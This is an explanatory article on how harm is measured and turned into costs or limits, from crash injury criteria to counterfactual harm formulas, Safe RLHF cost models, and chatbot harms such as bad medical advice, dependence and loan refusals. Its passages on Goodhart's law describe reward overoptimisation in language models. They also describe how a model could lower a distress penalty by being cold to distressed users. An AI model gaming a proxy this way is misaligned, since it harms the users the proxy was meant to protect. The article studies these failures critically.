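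Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so they would stay still after such a crash. It estimated that the old software would have caused a similar event with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the 271 million miles in Waymo's record would contain only about 3 to 27 such events, and a few million miles of testing could easily contain none. Developers therefore have to test for these situations deliberately, for example by placing a dummy under the car or feeding the software a false collision report.

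### When a proxy survives being optimised

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once governments use them for control. People now apply this observation, known as Goodhart's law, to almost any target. A proxy may track harm well, then stop tracking it once designers or software start optimizing the proxy score.

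In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguish several reasons a measure can diverge from what it is meant to track. The mildest is ordinary measurement error. Suppose each design's score is its true safety plus a random error, and that true safety and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A design that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points safer than the average design, because high scores tend to include errors in the design's favor. Choosing the highest-scoring design is still worthwhile.

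The same effect appears inside a planner. Suppose 30 candidate paths are equally dangerous and each estimate of expected harm has an independent, normally distributed error. The lowest estimate will be, on average, about two standard deviations below the truth. The real effect is probably smaller because neighbouring paths share many of their errors, but harm estimates for the chosen paths will still tend to be too low. Developers should therefore check those paths separately from the rejected ones.

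Results can be much worse if a few errors are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), a paper about training language models, shows mathematically that when extreme errors are common enough, optimisation can raise the score without limit while adding almost no real value. Stronger optimisation keeps producing real gains if such errors are very rare and independent of the true value. A planner that fails to detect a pedestrian makes an extreme error, because it assigns an expected harm near zero to a path through that person. The more paths it considers, the more likely it is to find such a path.

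Manheim and Garrabrant also describe how a measure can stop tracking harm because the relationship between them may hold only within the usual range. The Head Injury Criterion, for instance, works reasonably well for car crashes but not for slow robots. A slow robot's score is already almost irrelevant, so a designer would gain little by lowering it further.

A designer can also improve a proxy score without changing what causes the harm. Reinforcing only the driver's side raises a car's rating but does nothing for the passenger. Slowing a robot arm before contact, by contrast, reduces the energy of the impact whichever part of the body the arm hits. Speed is therefore a more reliable proxy than a head score, although a slow arm can still crush someone.

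Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured how a proxy fails in 2022. They trained one model to imitate the scores of another, which stood in for human judgement, and then optimised a language model's answers against the imitation. When they picked the best of many answers, the true score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far optimisation has moved the answers from where they began, and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The true score rises until *d* reaches *α*/(2*β*) and then falls, while the imitation's score keeps rising. Larger imitation models, and ones trained on more data, allowed more optimisation before the true score declined.

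The researchers could see the curve only because they also had the true score. For a robot or car, the nearest equivalent is a record of injuries that the designers didn't use to tune the machine. Judged against such records, the institute's crash ratings are imperfect but usable. Its study found that good ratings in its older front and side tests were associated with lower odds of most injuries in real crashes, for women as well as men.

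## Applying the method to AI harms that are not physical

A chatbot can give bad medical advice, a person can come to depend on one, and a lender's software can refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it. To turn such a harm into a limit or a cost, a developer would need what crash researchers have: a dose (something like force or delta-v), a graded outcome, a count of the people exposed, and a baseline to compare the outcome with.

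| | Bad medical advice | Dependence on a chatbot | Wrongly refused loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | None that is obvious, since one wrong sentence can do all the damage | Time spent, though the content matters too | Size of the loan |
| Graded outcome | Illness, disability, death | Questionnaire scores | Money lost, and what the person could not do without it |
| People exposed | Users who ask medical questions | Users and their hours | Applicants |
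| Baseline | What the patient would have done without the advice | How the person would have spent the time | Whether the applicant would have repaid, or borrowed elsewhere |

The baseline is the hardest part to supply. Engineers compare a collision with no contact, because a cyclist who wasn't hit would have ridden on unhurt. But someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain may already be having a heart attack and could die whatever answer they get.

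### Comparing an outcome with what would have happened otherwise

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned a common philosophical account of harm into a formula. On that account, an action harms people if they would have been better off without it. The researchers compare the action *a* with a chosen default action *ā*:

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a}=y^* \mid a,x,y)\;\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

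*x* is the person's circumstances, *y* is what happened, and *y*\* is an outcome that might have followed the default action. *U* is how good an outcome is for that person. The formula adds up how much better off the person would have been under the default, weighted by probability. It counts zero wherever the default would have been no better, so one patient's gain can't cancel another's loss.

The main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The table shows outcomes for 100 patients on each treatment.

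| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have survived untreated | 0 | 10 |

The two treatments have equal survival rates, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered on their own. If no treatment is the default and survival counts as 1, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is 30 patients for both treatments, because 80 survive instead of the 50 who would have survived untreated.

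To make a system avoid harm, the researchers subtract it from the utility with a weight *λ*:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

With any positive *λ*, treatment 1 now scores higher. If a better version of treatment 2 cured 85% and killed 15%, it would save five more patients per 100 than treatment 1 but kill 7.5 who would have lived. It would therefore score higher only if *λ* were below about 0.67. A person has to choose *λ*, just as they have to choose a severity weight.

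Someone also has to choose the default action. Richens and colleagues give the example of a doctor who fails to give a standard treatment. The doctor's natural default is to treat, so the inaction is harmful. A passer-by who does nothing causes no harm, because they have no duty to treat and their default is to do nothing.

A chatbot could plausibly be compared with several defaults, such as a web search or a call to a nurse. Suppose that among 1,000 people with the same symptom, 30 miss treatment they need after asking a chatbot, 50 would miss it after searching the web, and 10 would miss it after calling a nurse. The chatbot leaves 20 fewer people untreated than a search and 20 more than a nurse, so whether a developer reports a benefit or a harm depends on which default they choose.

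The same reasoning applies to money. Suppose Alice has $80 in the stock market and an AI assistant that can multiply her stake by up to 20, make a trade that adds a certain $10, or cancel the investment. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the stake by 20, which turns a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. An assistant that penalises variation in her return never makes the $10 trade, and cancels the investment if the penalty is large enough. This assistant treats ordinary market swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises counterfactual harm, with Alice's original investment as the default, never lowers her expected return.

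### What trials can show about this kind of harm

A clinical trial shows how many patients survive with a treatment and how many survive without it. It can't show both outcomes for the same patient. If *p*₀ is the survival rate without treatment and *p*₁ the rate with it, the share of patients whom the treatment kills but who would otherwise have lived lies between two bounds:

$$\max(0,\,p_0-p_1)\;\le\;\text{harm}\;\le\;\min(p_0,\,1-p_1)$$

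The trial results are the same for both treatments. *p*₀ is 0.5 and *p*₁ is 0.8, which shows only that each treatment harms between 0 and 20 patients per 100. The figures of 0 and 10 come from knowing how each treatment works, and the 10 also assumes that treatment 2 is equally likely to kill patients who would have recovered and patients who would not. When nobody knows the mechanism, Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound, which is cautious but gives both treatments the same score.

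This gap leads to their main theorem, which concerns objectives that depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Nearly all objectives in use are of this kind, even ones learned from human feedback. Such an objective scores two situations the same if their outcome statistics are identical, even when they involve different amounts of counterfactual harm. The researchers prove that for every objective of this kind, conditions can change so that it permits a needlessly harmful action, one with an alternative that does less harm and is at least as good on average. Retraining the system under the new conditions doesn't solve the problem. The theorem requires that the system have at least two alternatives to the default action and that the person's welfare depend on the outcome, not just on the action.

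Suppose a chatbot learns from users' feedback to recommend home remedies in a region without a clinic, where the remedies are better than nothing. If a clinic opens, some users who follow the same advice will do worse than they would have without it. The theorem proves that harmful changes exist for every such objective, but they may be rare. The proposed solution works only as well as its causal model. A system with a wrong model of what users would otherwise do can cause harm while calculating that it causes none.

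Richens and colleagues tested their measure on doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a dose-response model fitted to randomised trials. The dose with the greatest average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With *λ* at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the curve, a slightly lower dose halved the expected harm and reduced the effect by 0.2%, while an even lower dose cut the harm by 90% and the effect by 2%.

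That is a large reduction in harm with little lost in exchange, but it was calculated, and no patients took the adjusted doses. "Harm" here means that a patient's symptoms improved less than they would have without the drug. It doesn't include side effects such as weight gain unless they affect the symptom score. The result also depends on how the model assumes responses vary between patients.

The researchers then used the same model to show how an objective that looks cautious can fail. In the original model, a penalty on variation in outcomes also favours lower doses, because the predictions vary more as the dose rises. When the researchers changed the model so that untreated patients varied widely and higher doses reduced that variation, the penalty selected a dose that was both less effective and more harmful than the one with the best average effect.

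### Disputes over the definition

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) proposes a rival definition. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level of welfare, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome instead of a better one. The default is the welfare the person could reasonably expect, so the definition doesn't require a default action.

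Beckers and colleagues also use a broader test of causation. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have died of the disease anyway. Beckers and colleagues count these patients as harmed because the treatment killed them, while Richens and colleagues don't, because the patients would have been no better off untreated. Beckers and colleagues also count patients who die on treatment 1 when treatment 2 would have cured them. If being cured is the default, treatment 1 harms 16% of patients (20% die, and treatment 2 would have cured 80% of those) and treatment 2 harms 20%.

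One objection is that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. This is a serious problem for a system that only minimises harm, but less serious for the formula that subtracts harm, weighted by *λ*, from utility. Under that formula, leaving 100 patients untreated scores 50 and giving them treatment 2 scores 80 − 10*λ*, so doing nothing wins only if *λ* is above 3.

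Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts harm where there is none. In one of their examples, an officer doesn't rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second sharpshooter would have killed the soldier instead. Under the rival definition, the officer caused the death, because the fact that the second sharpshooter never fired is held fixed. Richens and colleagues also point out that the definition doesn't work for a continuous choice such as a drug dose.

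Even with the rival definition, the result depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues compare a drug that keeps a patient stable, at a welfare of 0.5, with surgery that cures most patients but kills some, say 10%. If the default is full health, the drug does 0.5 of harm and the surgery does 0.1. If the patient has grown used to being stable and the default is 0.5, the drug does no harm and the surgery does 0.05.

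Whether a refused loan is a harm or just a missed benefit also depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues make this point with tipping. A waiter is worse off without a tip, but they would call this a harm only where people normally tip. By the same reasoning, a bank harms a customer by refusing a loan it had promised, but a stranger who declines to lend to that customer does not harm them.

Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, reject comparisons that nobody can observe. They would call a treatment harmful only if patients like this one do worse on average with it, which a trial can measure. By that standard, treatments 1 and 2 are equally good. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), they argue that both kinds of definition lead to the same decisions in uncontroversial settings. The definitions lead to different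 decisions when someone gives more weight to a death that a treatment causes than to one it fails to prevent. Many doctors weigh deaths this way, and a chatbot's developer would have to decide whether to do the same.

In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) found a further problem when there are more than two options. Their hypothetical example has three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects).

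| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (rank 1), 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (rank 4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively resistant tuberculosis (rank 2), 1/2 are cured with side effects (rank 5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (rank 3), 1/6 are cured without side effects (rank 6) |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who always switched to an option that helped at least as many patients as it harmed could move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

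The circle arises because this method counts how many people are worse off but not by how much, and because the baseline changes with each comparison. The formula *V* avoids both problems by measuring the size of each loss and giving every option a single score against the same default. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines both a harm rate, the share of people who do worse under an action that is better on average, and a harm value, the expected size of their losses. The tuberculosis example is a good reason to use the harm value when there are several options.

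To measure the size of a loss, though, someone has to assign numbers to the outcomes. Sawant and Stensrud tried two scales that put the outcomes in the same order but ranked the treatments in opposite orders. One scale put strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, and the other reversed this. Severity weights raise the same problem, but here there are no crash costs or wage studies to help choose the numbers.

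### Harm costs learned from people's judgements

Developers of language models already train with a numerical cost for harm, but they derive it from people's opinions of the model's replies. The best-known method is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of which reply is more helpful and which is more harmful, then trains a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmfulness judgements.

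The cost model learns from pairs of replies, as *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) explains. If two replies have costs *c*₁ and *c*₂, the method assumes that the chance of a rater calling the first one more harmful is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_1-c_2)}}$$

If the first reply's cost is 2 higher than the second's, about 88% of raters would pick the first as worse. Crash researchers use the same logistic curve to predict injury, but here it predicts raters' judgments. Adding 10 to every cost would leave the predictions unchanged, so comparisons alone can't show how high a cost is acceptable. To set that limit, people also have to judge which replies are acceptable.

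Training then makes replies as helpful as possible while keeping the average cost at or below a limit *d*. According to *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), the software does this by maximising

$$r - \lambda\,(c-d)$$

where *r* is the reward and *λ* is a price on harm that the software adjusts during training. While the average cost is above the limit, the price rises.

A limit on average cost is much weaker than the hard limit in a robot's controller. For example, 99 replies with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 50 average −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. The limit also applies only during training, so it doesn't block a harmful reply once people are using the model. Requiring every possible reply to stay below the limit would be stricter, but that is hard to do with neural networks, so researchers limit the average instead.

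Later methods improve how developers enforce the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two other successors. One constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average cost. The other, SafeDPO, replaces reinforcement learning with simpler supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model writes its reply.

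None of these changes makes the cost a better measure of harm. A guarantee that the average cost is below the limit still applies to predicted ratings. Researchers also reuse cost models, as car developers reused the Munich injury curves. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on a small language model with a cost model published by the Safe RLHF team. If that cost model scores some kind of reply wrongly, each system trained on it may repeat the error.

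A rating differs from a measured injury because the rater sees only the text. Sawant and Stensrud cite a 2024 study in which medical experts judged a considerable portion of chatbots' medical advice to be potentially harmful. Such a study can find dangerous answers before anyone follows them, but it doesn't measure how many patients would follow them or what those patients would have done otherwise. A reply that recommends drinking bleach looks much worse than a calm reply that chest pain is probably indigestion, but few adults would drink the bleach, while the calm reply could delay treatment for a heart attack.

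Pain thresholds are also subjective, but the person who feels the pain reports it, and a machine records the force at which they do. Someone rating an AI's advice is guessing at harm to another person. To test these guesses, researchers would have to follow users after they received advice and check whether those who got the worst-rated replies did worse.

### Measuring what a chatbot does to its users

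Dependence and loneliness look easier to measure, because time spent with a chatbot can serve as the dose and psychologists have questionnaires for the outcome. But people choose how much time they spend with a chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much of the outcome that time caused.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 people are lonely, and 40% of the lonely people use a chatbot heavily, compared with 10% of the others. Then 63% of the heavy users are lonely and 22% of everyone else is, even if the chatbot has no effect on anyone. A cost per minute based on these figures would penalise the chatbot for attracting lonely people.

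A randomised trial avoids this, but only for whatever the researchers assign at random. If they assign people to a warm or a neutral chatbot and let them talk for as long as they like, the trial can support a cost on warmth but not on minutes. To draw a curve of loneliness against time, researchers would have to assign the time as well. Questionnaire scores, like AIS grades, may only rank outcomes. As with the pain tests, a trial that excludes people with mental illness can't be used to set a limit for them.

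Developers can also count conversations that show signs of distress. They know how many people use their product, so they have the denominator for calculating a rate, which robot makers often lack. But when a problem is rare, even a good detector can greatly overstate how common it is. If 1,000 of a million users are in crisis, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 10,890 people, of whom only 900 are in crisis.

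Even a perfect count of distressed users would not show how many became distressed because of the chatbot. The count can still help a developer decide how many crisis specialists to consult, or notice a sudden change after an update. It would make a poor training penalty, because a model could lower it by being so cold that distressed people stopped writing. This would be a harmful case of Goodhart's law, since those people might then have nobody to talk to. A fairer test would randomly assign users to two versions of the model and later ask all of them how they were, including those who had stopped using it.

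Mistaken loan refusals are the easiest of the three harms to measure, because a lender can test how many refused applicants would have repaid, which normally nobody learns. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people, then lends to 400 of them chosen at random. If 280 repay, about 7,000 of the refusals were probably mistaken, give or take about 450. The other 120 borrowers default and may end up in worse trouble than if the lender had refused them. The experiment also doesn't show how many of the refused applicants could have borrowed elsewhere.

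Watching a system's decisions can't replace this kind of experiment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied what an observer can infer about an AI system's expectations from its decisions and their results. They assumed that the system correctly predicts the effects of its decisions and chooses the best one by its own model of the world. Even then, the observer can only narrow down how much counterfactual harm the system expects to cause. The observer can't infer at all whether the system expects a decision to turn out the same for an applicant as it would if they belonged to another group.

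### Stated principles in place of a cost

A developer can instead write down principles and train a model to apply them with judgement. OpenAI takes this approach in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave.

One reason to prefer principles is that using a flawed number can do more damage than using none. Training a model against a flawed cost function pushes it toward whatever replies score well, including ones that the raters never imagined. A principle such as "don't discourage people from getting medical care they may need" covers cases that no data set contains, and it can be applied according to context. Detailed information about overdoses may help a nurse and endanger someone in despair, so an average over all users would describe neither well. Members of the public can also read a principle and object to it, which is much harder to do with the weights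 of a cost model.

The main argument against relying on principles is that they conflict, and a list of them rarely specifies how much of one to give up for another. A model that must be both helpful and careful will still settle on some balance between the two, but unless the company states the intended tradeoff, nobody outside it can tell whether that balance was deliberate. Two companies could publish the same principles and release models that harm people at very different rates. Principles may not avoid learned costs either. If a developer trains a model on scores, from raters or another model, of how well its replies follow the principles, those scores have the same weakness as a harm rating because they judge the text rather than what happens to the user.

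There is a stronger case for using principles to guide the model and measured outcomes to check those principles. For example, a developer could randomly assign users who mention chest pain to either a cautious chatbot that tells all of them to call an ambulance or one that asks questions first. Suppose the cautious version leads to 3 fewer untreated heart attacks and 600 more unnecessary ambulance calls per 10,000 users. Choosing it means accepting 200 unnecessary calls for each untreated heart attack prevented, and doctors, ambulance services and patients can then debate whether that is too many.
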